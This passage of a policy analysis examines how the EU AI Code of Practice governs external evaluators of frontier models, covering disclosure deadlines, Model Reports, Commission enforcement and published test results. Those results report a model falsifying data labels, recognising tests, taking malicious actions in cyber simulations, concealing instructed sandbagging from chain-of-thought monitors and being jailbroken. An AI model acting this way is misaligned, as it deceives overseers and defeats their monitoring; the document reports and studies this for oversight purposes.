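However, the Code may protect fewer people than the 2024 proposal, which was meant for good-faith researchers in general. That proposal suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could help decide who received access, so that companies could not favour friendly researchers. Under the Code, the company decides, and its promise covers "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those it has selected under the same measure. A researcher who tests the model through an ordinary paid account could argue that the promise covers anyone who meets the glossary's definition of an independent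 external evaluator. That argument has some force because the glossary does not mention selection, but applying first would be safer. The case for a wider safe harbour is as strong as it was in 2024 for researchers whom the company has not selected.

### The 30-business-day rule

The fifth condition requires evaluators to follow the company's disclosure procedure, so a company could write a procedure that never let them publish. To prevent this, the procedure must specify that the company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings.

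Suppose a researcher reports a finding on Monday 1 March 2027. If counting starts the next day and public holidays count as business days, the thirtieth business day is Monday 12 April. The company can delay publication until then at most, unless it has grounds for an exception. If the procedure excludes Good Friday (26 March) and Easter Monday (29 March), the deadline moves to Wednesday 14 April. Neither is a US federal holiday, so an American company using its home calendar would still arrive at 12 April. The procedure should specify which calendar applies.

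The period starts when the company is told of the findings, whether or not it has confirmed or fixed the problem. It cannot gain time by leaving the report unread. It might claim that an email saying "we have found something serious" did not contain the findings, so researchers should send the full details at once and keep proof of the date.

The six-week maximum is fairly short compared with the 90 days that security researchers often give software companies, and a company can set a shorter period. It is unclear whether a company may delay publication of findings that are not vulnerabilities, such as a low score on a test of honesty, because the procedure is for "vulnerability disclosure" but the limit applies to "findings" in general. There is little reason to delay publishing an honesty score, since nobody can use it to attack the model.

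### How wide the exception is

The company can delay publication longer if this is "exceptionally necessary", for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. How much delay this allows depends on the finding.

The clearest case is a prompt that reliably makes a model give useful help with a chemical weapon. If the company needs until May to fix the problem, publishing the prompt on 12 April would put people in danger. But the researcher could still report that such a prompt exists, how often it works and how the company responded. Only the details an attacker could use need a longer delay.

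The company has a much weaker case if the finding is merely embarrassing. A report that its safeguards fail twice as often as a competitor's might lead a few attackers to choose its model. The company could claim that this increases the risk, but it would have to show that the increase was material and that the risk was systemic in the AI Act's sense. Most bad publicity would not meet that standard, nor would a planned product launch or a falling share price.

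Faults are harder to handle in models whose parameters are public, because the company cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Disclosure might be as dangerous in a year as it is today, but the exception allows only "a longer timeline", which implies that the company cannot delay it forever. The best solution would again be to publish the conclusion and leave out the method.

The Code also gives material risk only as an example, which leaves room for other grounds. If the same trick works on models from four companies, a short extension to let all four fix it seems justified.

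The exception is narrow, but companies can apply it broadly in practice because Measure 3.5 does not specify who decides whether it applies, set a maximum extension or require the company to inform the AI Office. A researcher who disagrees that the exception applies can wait, or can publish and risk losing the protection against retaliation. Companies could make this fairer by committing in their procedures to give written reasons, set an end date and let the researcher publish a redacted version in the meantime.

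### What the Taskforce discussed in July 2026

The Signatory Taskforce discussed post-market monitoring on 17 July 2026. The AI Office's own report of the meeting could not be found, so this account relies on secondary sources. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office explained how companies can analyse the use of their models after release to support monitoring and risk assessment. Neither this summary nor CADE's other summary mentions evaluator access, selection criteria or retaliation.

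Digital Magazin (2026), a German trade publication, explicitly links the discussion to Measure 3.5 and dates the AI Office's report to 3 August. It also presents the meeting as imposing new monitoring requirements on providers, whereas CADE describes only how usage analysis can help. CADE's version is more plausible because the Code already required monitoring.

A company's usage logs show what people have done with a model, while an outside evaluator with a helpful-only version can test what someone could do with it. Only the company can see the logs, so better usage analysis does not reduce the need for evaluators.

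Outside evidence could also help with "marginal-risk" clauses, another subject of the meeting. These clauses, which appear in some companies' Frameworks, allow a company to change its approach to safety if competitors release potentially unsafe models. The AI Office insisted that companies use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin asks who would decide whether a competitor's model is really less safe, and reports that the AI Office has not yet presented a final method. Published tests by evaluators independent of both companies would be better evidence than either company's claims.

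## Reporting to the AI Office and how it enforces the duties

Signatories tell the AI Office about outside evaluation mainly through the Model Report, which covers the evaluators who tested the model under Appendix 3.5. They do not have to describe the access they give researchers after release, so the Office has to ask about that separately. If a company's account is vague or unconvincing, the Commission can demand information, test the model itself, restrict its sale and impose fines.

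### What the Model Report must contain

Measures 7.2 to 7.4 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues contain seven items that relate to external evaluation. A signatory that delivers its full report late must first send an interim version, which has to include only one of these items.

| What the signatory must report | Measure | In the interim version? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether and how outside evaluators' input informed the decision to release | 7.2, point 3 | Yes |
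| All relevant evaluation results, how the tests worked, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each | 7.3, points 1(e) and 1(f) | No |
| The access and other resources that evaluators received | 7.3, point 1(g) | No |
| Why the model counts as similarly safe or safer, if the signatory relies on that exemption | 7.3, point 1(h) | No |
| Any available reports by the outside evaluators | 7.4, point 1 | No |
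| Why the signatory used no outside evaluator, if it used none | 7.4, point 2 | No |
| Why it chose its evaluator | 7.4, point 3 | No |

Signatories must also describe the access and resources of their internal teams, so the Office can compare them with what external evaluators received. If the company's own staff could fine-tune the model for six weeks and the external evaluator could only send prompts for six days, the Office can ask the company why both were adequate.

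The requirement to provide random samples is harder to reconcile with the rest of the Code. It covers every relevant evaluation, presumably including those by outsiders, but before release a signatory may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's permission. The evaluator would have to agree to share a few samples with the signatory or send them directly to the Office.

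The signatory explains its choice of evaluator "based on the qualification criteria", which cover expertise, security and confidentiality. The Code does not expressly require this explanation to include evidence of the evaluator's independence. The AI Office would need that evidence to carry out its July 2026 proposal to score evaluators' independence.

### Evaluators who report directly

A signatory can arrange for an outside evaluator to send a description of its access straight to the AI Office, in place of the signatory's own description, when the signatory delivers its Model Report. The evaluator's description could be more accurate because the evaluator knows what access it actually got, which may differ from what the signatory agreed to give. SecureBio, for example, got less time with OpenAI's Astra model than agreed.

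But the signatory makes that choice, and a company that gave poor access would probably prefer to write the description itself. The option also covers only access and resources, not findings. If the evaluator disagrees with the company's version, the evaluator's contract may prevent it from telling the Office, so contracts should expressly allow evaluators to speak to the Office at any time. The Office has also introduced a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, both with confidentiality measures, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks from work they did for it. This seems to include evaluators the company hired.

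The Office receives the evaluator's findings in the evaluator's own report. The signatory must attach any available report, as far as this respects existing confidentiality obligations and leaves evaluators in control of publication. An evaluator can therefore let the Office read a report without making it public. Attaching a report does not imply endorsement, so the signatory can submit a critical report and dispute its conclusions. But the measure preserves only the control over publication that the evaluator already has. In Anthropic's lowest tier of access, for instance, evaluators need the company's permission to publish.

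Confidentiality is a poor reason for keeping a report from the AI Office. The signatory must give the Office an unredacted Model Report, except where national security law requires redactions, and the AI Act obliges the Office to protect confidential information. If the agreement with the evaluator protects only the signatory's secrets, the signatory can consent to sharing the report.

### When the report is due and what the public sees

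The Model Report is due by the time the signatory places the model on the market. The Code does not give the Office time to review the report before release, so a company could send the report and release the model on the same day.

A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may also deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends the interim version without delay. For a model released on Thursday 3 September 2026, the full report would then be due on Thursday 24 September. During those three weeks, the Office would have the company's account of how outside input affected its decision, but it might not have the evaluator's report, a description of the evaluator's access or the reason there was no evaluator.

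The delay is reasonable for paperwork on a test that ended just before the launch. It is much harder to justify for an explanation of why a company used no evaluator, because the company must have known the reason before it released the model. If a company includes that explanation in the interim version, the Office could treat this as a sign of good faith.

The public sees far less, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of the Model Report only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They need not publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards, but the company may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken those safeguards. The Code does not expressly require the summary to name the evaluators, describe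 their access or explain why the company used none. A summary can therefore comply with the Code without showing whether any outsider tested the model. If an evaluator publishes its own report, that is likely to be a better source.

### What a reviewer should look for

The duty to use outside evaluators applies separately to each systemic risk, so a reviewer should go through the Model Report risk by risk and check that each has either an evaluator or a reason for not having one.

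An unnamed evaluator is a warning sign. The Code does not expressly require the name, but without it a company can hardly explain why it chose that evaluator, and nobody can check the financial ties of an evaluator described only as "a leading research organisation".

A company that claims an exemption also needs to give evidence for it. If it compared its model with a safe reference model, the reviewer should be able to find the name of that model, both sets of benchmark scores and the safety margin. If its search for an evaluator failed, the reviewer needs the dates of the call, the terms offered and the reasons the company appointed none of the candidates. A company that used an evaluator for one risk may claim that it doesn't have to explain a failed search for another, but it always has to justify treating a model as similarly safe or safer than the reference model.

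General descriptions of access are of little use. Here are two invented entries about the same cyber evaluation:

- "A trusted external partner received appropriate access to the model before launch."
- "Example Lab tested the release candidate and a helpful-only version from 1 to 26 February 2027 through a hosted interface. It could read the chains of thought but could not fine-tune the model. Our own team could."

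Only the second entry gives the reviewer something to check. The reviewer can compare it with the evaluator's report and ask why the evaluator could not fine-tune the model.

A test period of only a few days may be acceptable, for example if the evaluator was repeating an automated test on a new version. But the company should explain why the period was short, and if it cannot, the reviewer should check whether the company left a wider safety margin. The reviewer should also ask what the company did with the results. A list of findings, responses and remaining disagreements is much harder to fake than a statement that the company "took the findings into account", which it could make even if it had ignored them.

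Martino Lena argues that a provider can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little. She cites, among other examples, OpenAI's decision to release Astra although monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. A reviewer should know about such a change because it also weakens any outside test that relied on the chain of thought. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that it can compare companies. For outside evaluation, a standard form would achieve much of this. The Office could use it to ask every signatory for the evaluator's name, the dates, the model versions, the access given and any objections the company had not resolved.

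### Information requests and the Commission's own evaluations

If a report leaves doubts, the AI Office will normally start by talking to the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as the Office's "first tool of choice" and says the Office planned, if anything, to intensify them after it gained its formal powers on 2 August 2026. It may use those powers where dialogue is not enough.

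Suppose a signatory reports that outsiders found no dangerous cyber capability, but omits the test's length and the model version. The Commission could request the missing details under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can ask for the documents the provider drew up to comply with the Act and any other information needed to assess compliance, which here could include the evaluator's contract and the access dates. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request.

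If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, it can also do this to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In either case, the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission kept the level of access it had proposed in April, which can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. It can also demand the source code and the ability to change the system's state during a test. The provider may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation,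 and may have to switch off logging that would record what the Commission's testers do. Private evaluators have to negotiate with the provider for most of these terms.

The Commission's rules on independence also go further than the Code's definition. When it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. The rules therefore cover an evaluator that depends on a competitor, while the definition in the Code's glossary does not. The provider can submit a reasoned objection to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

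The Commission only has to take those contracts into account, so it can still appoint people who have recently worked for a developer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner still", so the Commission may need to appoint such people. The article cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

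An evaluation by the Commission does not replace the outside tests that a signatory owes before release, but in the cyber example it could show whether those tests were any good. If the Commission's experts found a serious hacking ability that the earlier evaluator had missed in the same model version, this would be strong evidence that the earlier evaluator had too little access or time.

### Corrective measures and fines

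The Commission could then request measures under Article 93. If its evaluation had raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it could require the company to add safeguards. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission has a weaker basis for ordering the company to repeat the outside test. *Article 93* lets it request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and authorised representatives, but not with Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate systemic-risk models. The company could still offer further outside tests as part of a commitment to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make such commitments binding.

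In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if the provider appears to have infringed the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer an information request properly, does not comply with a measure under Article 93 or refuses access for an evaluation (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Breaking the Code is not a separate ground, so the Commission would have to show that a provider without an external test also infringed the Act.

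A false answer to a formal request about evaluators would be easier to punish than a misleading statement in a Model Report. The company sends that report under the Code, not in response to an Article 91 request, so a misleading statement in it may not fall under the same ground for punishment. The Office therefore has a good reason to put its most important questions in a formal request, even if the company has already answered them in its report.

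Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

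Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can also ask to see the Commission's file. Developers sometimes release new models only weeks apart, so the provider may have replaced the model by the time this process ends. A fine can still deter future breaches, but information requests and interim measures are more useful for a model that is already causing concern.

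### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission first used these powers on Monday 24 August 2026, the date given by Mätzler. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but that must be too late. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had used its powers that week, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that companies had been sent requests.

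One set of requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave external evaluators, how they took outside safety recommendations into account and how they monitored the use of their models after release. It also asked how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model. The questions about access and recommendations closely match what signatories must put in their Model Reports. But the Commission can also send a formal request to a company that has not signed the Code and sends no such report.

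The Office did not send a request to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. A company that received no request may therefore have answered the same questions informally. The number of companies that had to answer questions about evaluators is not public. Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen, and Mondaq both report that the requests sent to more than 30 companies were the ones about copyright.

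Each request was titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 obliges providers to supply what the Commission asks for. According to Euractiv, if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine.

In October, the Commission was still reviewing replies. Arab 48 reported that Virkkunen also mentioned guidance for companies on evaluating their models and on the time this takes. If the guidance covers outside evaluations as well as internal tests, it could help outside evaluators who get only a few days with a model. Public reports up to early December 2026 mention no evaluation under Article 92, no corrective measure and no fine. Some replies may still have been unsatisfactory, because the Office can also deal with weak answers in private dialogue.

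## What signatories have done in practice

Signatories use outside evaluators, but public documents show that even evaluators with fairly deep access may get only a few days. Model Reports go to the AI Office, not the public, so outsiders depend on what companies and evaluators choose to publish. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, describes tests by five named organisations and four unnamed ones. The public evidence on Anthropic is patchier and includes a long dispute over access for an EU agency. A detail missing from a public document is not evidence of a breach, since the company may have given it to the AI Office.

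### What companies have promised beyond the Code

All seven signatories that probably have systemic-risk models accepted the same wording in the Code. Some have since made further promises, which tend to be vaguer than that wording.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it was "committed to embedding external assessors" and called close collaboration with independent safety organisations a core part of its safety work, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its statement did not set a minimum testing time or level of access, or promise that assessors could publish. OpenAI set some of these terms in its November agreements, and they differ by evaluator. Anthropic also varies its terms, letting only evaluators in its upper tiers publish without its permission.

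Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business behind Grok, joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the White House accord in September. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, also signed. NPR quotes the accord's pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices. This requires much less than the Code, because one auditor would be enough for all risks and could review a company's procedures without testing a model. NPR did not list Microsoft, Amazon or Mistral, but the Code already commits them to more than the accord would.

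### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

The table is based mainly on OpenAI's system card. Some evaluators also published their own accounts, such as *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks.

| Evaluator | Subject | Version and access | Length of testing | Own publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Unauthorised attacks, sabotage of safety research, ease of monitoring | Raw chain of thought | "Limited"; no figure given | Yes |
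| Apollo Research | Strategic deception and sabotage | Near-final version; chain of thought on two days | Three days | None found |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and tasks; refusals | Helpful-only version, pre-release version and two versions with safeguards | Four business days | Disclosure of test conditions; no full report found |
| Irregular | Cyber offence | Version undisclosed in the card; isolated environment without public internet | Undisclosed in the card | Yes |
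| Gray Swan | Malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | Version with safeguards on | Undisclosed in the card | None found |
| Four unnamed companies | Ways around the safeguards | Test interface that showed which stage blocked a request | Undisclosed in the card | Untraceable without names |

The table does not cover the current Frameworks and system cards of the other six developers, which a full comparison would need. Those developers' absence is not evidence that they use fewer evaluators or disclose less.

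The tests in the table cover at least part of three of the four specified systemic risks. Irregular tested for cyber offence, UK AISI and Apollo for behaviour connected with loss of control, and SecureBio for biological threats. OpenAI treats biological and chemical threats as one category and concentrates on biology because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. None of the tests covered the manipulation of people, or chemical, radiological or nuclear harm. OpenAI may have used other evaluators for those subjects, relied on an exemption or explained the gap in its Model Report.

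OpenAI ran its own tests of whether Astra could speed up AI research, which is relevant to loss of control as the Code defines it. In one, the model solved 32 of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, which was below OpenAI's threshold for High capability. OpenAI names no outside evaluator in its account of these tests, although a company's own engineers have an obvious stake in the results.

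Outsiders also helped OpenAI design its biology assessment. OpenAI surveyed 14 external experts when it set provisional danger thresholds for three new tests, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. Such advice can improve a test, but it does not satisfy the pre-release evaluation duty, because the advisers did not evaluate the model.

### What evaluators reported about time and access

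At least three of the five named evaluators worked under tight time limits. SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days for its evaluation. It applies its own principles, which expand on the AEF-1 standard, to every assessment.

Apollo had three days to test Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo believes that, with so little time and so much awareness of the test, low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

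UK AISI said that limited time had reduced the depth of its work on monitoring. It could not complete tests of how easily Astra evades monitors when working as an agent. AISI had also intended to monitor its own cyber evaluations by relying on reasoning summaries, which users see in place of the raw chain of thought, but it found that up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated cyber tasks.

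In its other tests, AISI ran Astra in simulations of difficult cyber exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra carried out malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI reported a higher figure on 28 September, 29.2% of runs compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The higher figure may reflect a different setting, since the rate changed so much with the instructions. Readers can compare these figures only because AISI published results separately from OpenAI.

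Evaluators may also be unable to check a fix before release. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards to address an issue before releasing the model in April 2026, but UK AISI was unable to verify the final configuration. OpenAI said its external red-teaming had confirmed that this configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak (a way to get dangerous help past the safeguards). Other outsiders had therefore apparently tested the final version, although the public depended on OpenAI to report what they found. Transformer's conclusion that the public had only OpenAI's word slightly overstates the problem. A signatory could let evaluators check a fix by reserving two or three days before launch for them to repeat the failed tests.

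Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, called transparency in the field "quite poor overall right now". Both have an interest in stronger terms for evaluators, but the record on Astra supports the claim that evaluators are rushed. It offers less support for complaints about access to different versions of the model, because SecureBio got a helpful-only version and the four unnamed companies received feedback that ordinary customers do not see.

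OpenAI monitors all tool-using Astra traffic inside the company, "including evaluations and training runs". If this monitoring covered outsiders' tests before release, the Code required OpenAI to get the evaluators' express permission. OpenAI does not address this in its descriptions of the outside tests. Its arrangement with the four unnamed companies is easier to reconcile with the Code, because OpenAI asks them to submit their attacks so that it can reproduce them and fix the vulnerabilities.

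### A less informative chain of thought

Several evaluators could read Astra's reasoning, but that access is less useful than it was for earlier models. OpenAI found that Astra writes shorter chains of thought, which more often omit the evidence a monitor needs. Astra can also control what it writes in them much better. When UK AISI told the models how to write their reasoning, for example, Astra complied in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%.

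AISI also estimated that Astra could solve maths problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty without writing out a chain of thought, compared with less than 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be inflated if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

This matters most for tests of sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and mentioned the monitor, but did not ask it to hide anything, the monitor caught it about as often as when Astra did not know about the monitor. The experiment shows that Astra can conceal underperformance when instructed to, but does not show that it does so unprompted.

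OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's activations instead of its chain of thought. Evaluators have a good reason to ask for access to activations too. Appendix 3.4 already lists activations, but none of the access in the table includes them. A signatory would find it harder to argue that the chain of thought alone is adequate for testing a model like Astra for sandbagging.

### When the company's own tests found more

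OpenAI's staff reached a more alarming result on Astra's cyber abilities than outside evaluators did, contrary to the common worry that a company will test its own model less severely than an outsider would.

Irregular found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It judged that attackers using Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave the model source code, web access and up to 64 subagents working in parallel, then supervised it without suggesting ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. That version lacked some standard protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra took control of a hardened operating system's core within 12 hours.

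OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its scheme. Someone who had seen only Irregular's results might have chosen a lower level. The two teams' targets differed, and OpenAI does not state Irregular's computing budget, so the comparison cannot show that more resources would have changed Irregular's findings. Still, the difference in results is a reason for the AI Office to compare the time and tools available to the developer and the outside evaluator before it treats an outside result as confirmation that a model is safe.

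The tests of Astra's safeguards followed a similar pattern. The four unnamed companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search did find new ways to get help with developing attacks, which the company then took steps to block. OpenAI's internal testers could read the chain of thought and the safeguards' internal policies, which OpenAI acknowledges gave them a significant advantage. One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack. The outside companies' results would be a good sign if they tested the safeguards after those fixes, but if they tested earlier, they missed methods that OpenAI's better-equipped testers found.

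### How the same answers produce different scores

Even honestly reported scores can mislead. SecureBio wrote 322 virology questions that OpenAI uses in its assessment. OpenAI reported that Astra answered 55.8% correctly, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct. SecureBio reported 57.8% on what appears to be the same test, excluding the questions the model refused. By that method, OpenAI's run would have scored about 60.2%, so some of the gap must come from other differences between the runs.

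All of these figures are far above OpenAI's threshold of 31%. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, however, the outcome depended on the method. Astra answered 38 questions correctly and refused about 16.

| Treatment of refusals | Score | Above the 80% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 63.3% | No |
| Leave them out | 86.4% | Yes |
| Count them as correct | 90.0% | Yes |

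OpenAI used the last method, which is the most cautious one for testing dangerous capabilities, and published the lowest score alongside it. A reader given a single score without the method could have drawn the opposite conclusion.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) compared three companies' public reports with STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. It counted how many criteria each report at least partly met for a given test.

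| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Highest result for any test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Highest result for any test | 5 of 19 (26%) |

For any single test, the reports generally met far fewer criteria than developers had met at least once across all the reports. Much of the missing information was therefore of a kind that at least one company had published. Developers also reported the same tests, including SecureBio's virology test, in different ways.

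All three models came out before the Code's obligations began, so these figures are only a baseline. They also measure how well companies explained their results, which a company could do perfectly without letting an outsider run a test. Scoring developers against the Code itself from public documents would have a similar limit. The reasons for choosing an evaluator, or for having none, belong in a confidential Model Report, so a company that complied could still score low because its reasons weren't public.

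### Anthropic, ENISA and Mythos

Anthropic and OpenAI share several evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Irregular. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* names Irregular as Anthropic's partner in the cyber tests that went wrong in 2026. An evaluator that works for both companies can compare their models, but it could also come to depend on these two large clients for most of its income.

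The longest public dispute over access to an Anthropic model involved ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and limited access to about 40 partner organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. The only partner outside the United States was Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). After weeks of talks with the European Commission, Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May.

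The Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June, but the two sides had not agreed on terms. Info.sk reports that one sensitive question was what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the June export controls then complicated the talks, and that foreign institutions' access remained uncertain even after Washington eased the controls.

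On 10 September, 101 days after confirming the offer, the Commission announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) noted that selected partners had received the model three months earlier. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 nine days before the announcement, and the Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg that ENISA would not have access to it. According to The New Indian Express, OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including Astra.

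ENISA's access does not by itself fulfil the pre-release evaluation duty. The agency began testing Mythos 5 months after its release to partners, too late to inform that release decision. Cyber offence is also only one of the specified risks, so Anthropic would still need evaluators for the others unless an exemption applied.

The arrangement with ENISA does not fulfil the post-release access duty either. That duty calls for published criteria, applications from researchers and an adequate number of evaluators for each risk, whereas ENISA obtained its place through negotiations between the Commission and Anthropic. If Anthropic did ask for access to EU systems in return, that would also fit badly with the Code, which requires free access.

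The access also has a different purpose. Bloomberg's sources said in the spring that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing software flaws, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. Members may use Mythos only for defence. An agency can find hundreds of flaws in European software this way without learning how easily a criminal could bypass the model's safeguards, the kind of question an evaluator would ask.

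Access through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, is more restricted than access to a helpful-only model. With Daybreak access, Astra completed 92% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited, up from 2.4% without it. But on OpenAI's test of more advanced cyber requests, it fully completed only 3.5%. The remaining restrictions suit the programme's purpose, but an evaluator measuring Astra's full abilities would need a version with fewer of them.

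ENISA's work could still count towards the Code. The agency does not appear to depend on Anthropic financially or in its management, so it might qualify as an independent external evaluator if it tested for systemic risk on suitable terms. Anthropic could then use its findings in a later assessment. ENISA's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 does not prove a breach, because neither duty entitles a particular organisation to access. If Anthropic offered that model only to partners outside the EU, it may not have placed the model on the EU market.

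### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators depend on a company's staff to explain its systems, find records and repair broken tests. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them said OpenAI had cited their contact with outside organisations.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing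 in writing.

In his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he believes he lost his job for a different reason, which is that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang's account does not involve evaluators. She wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, and that she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

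OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It first told the Wall Street Journal that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a 9 October statement quoted by Financial Express, it also referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in an open letter. OpenAI has not published the evidence, and METR declined to comment.

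The public record does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. A company has to be able to discipline an employee who gives an evaluator secrets the evaluator is not permitted to see, since confidentiality is one of the Code's conditions for access. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI did not tell its main contact with an evaluator which rule he had broken. His former colleagues would then have had no way to know which conversations were safe, and the cautious choice would be to tell evaluators as little as possible.

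Even if the researchers' account is accurate, the dismissals would not clearly breach either evaluator duty. The promise not to retaliate after release protects evaluators, not the employees who help them. But a signatory must give evaluators adequate information and support before release, and may fail to do this if its staff are afraid to answer questions. Companies could reduce that risk by giving each contact person a written list of what they may share and the name of a colleague who can approve anything else.

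Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI had not stopped by mid-November, when METR was one of the four evaluators that signed agreements with the company.

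## Whether the Code's commitments work like statutory rights

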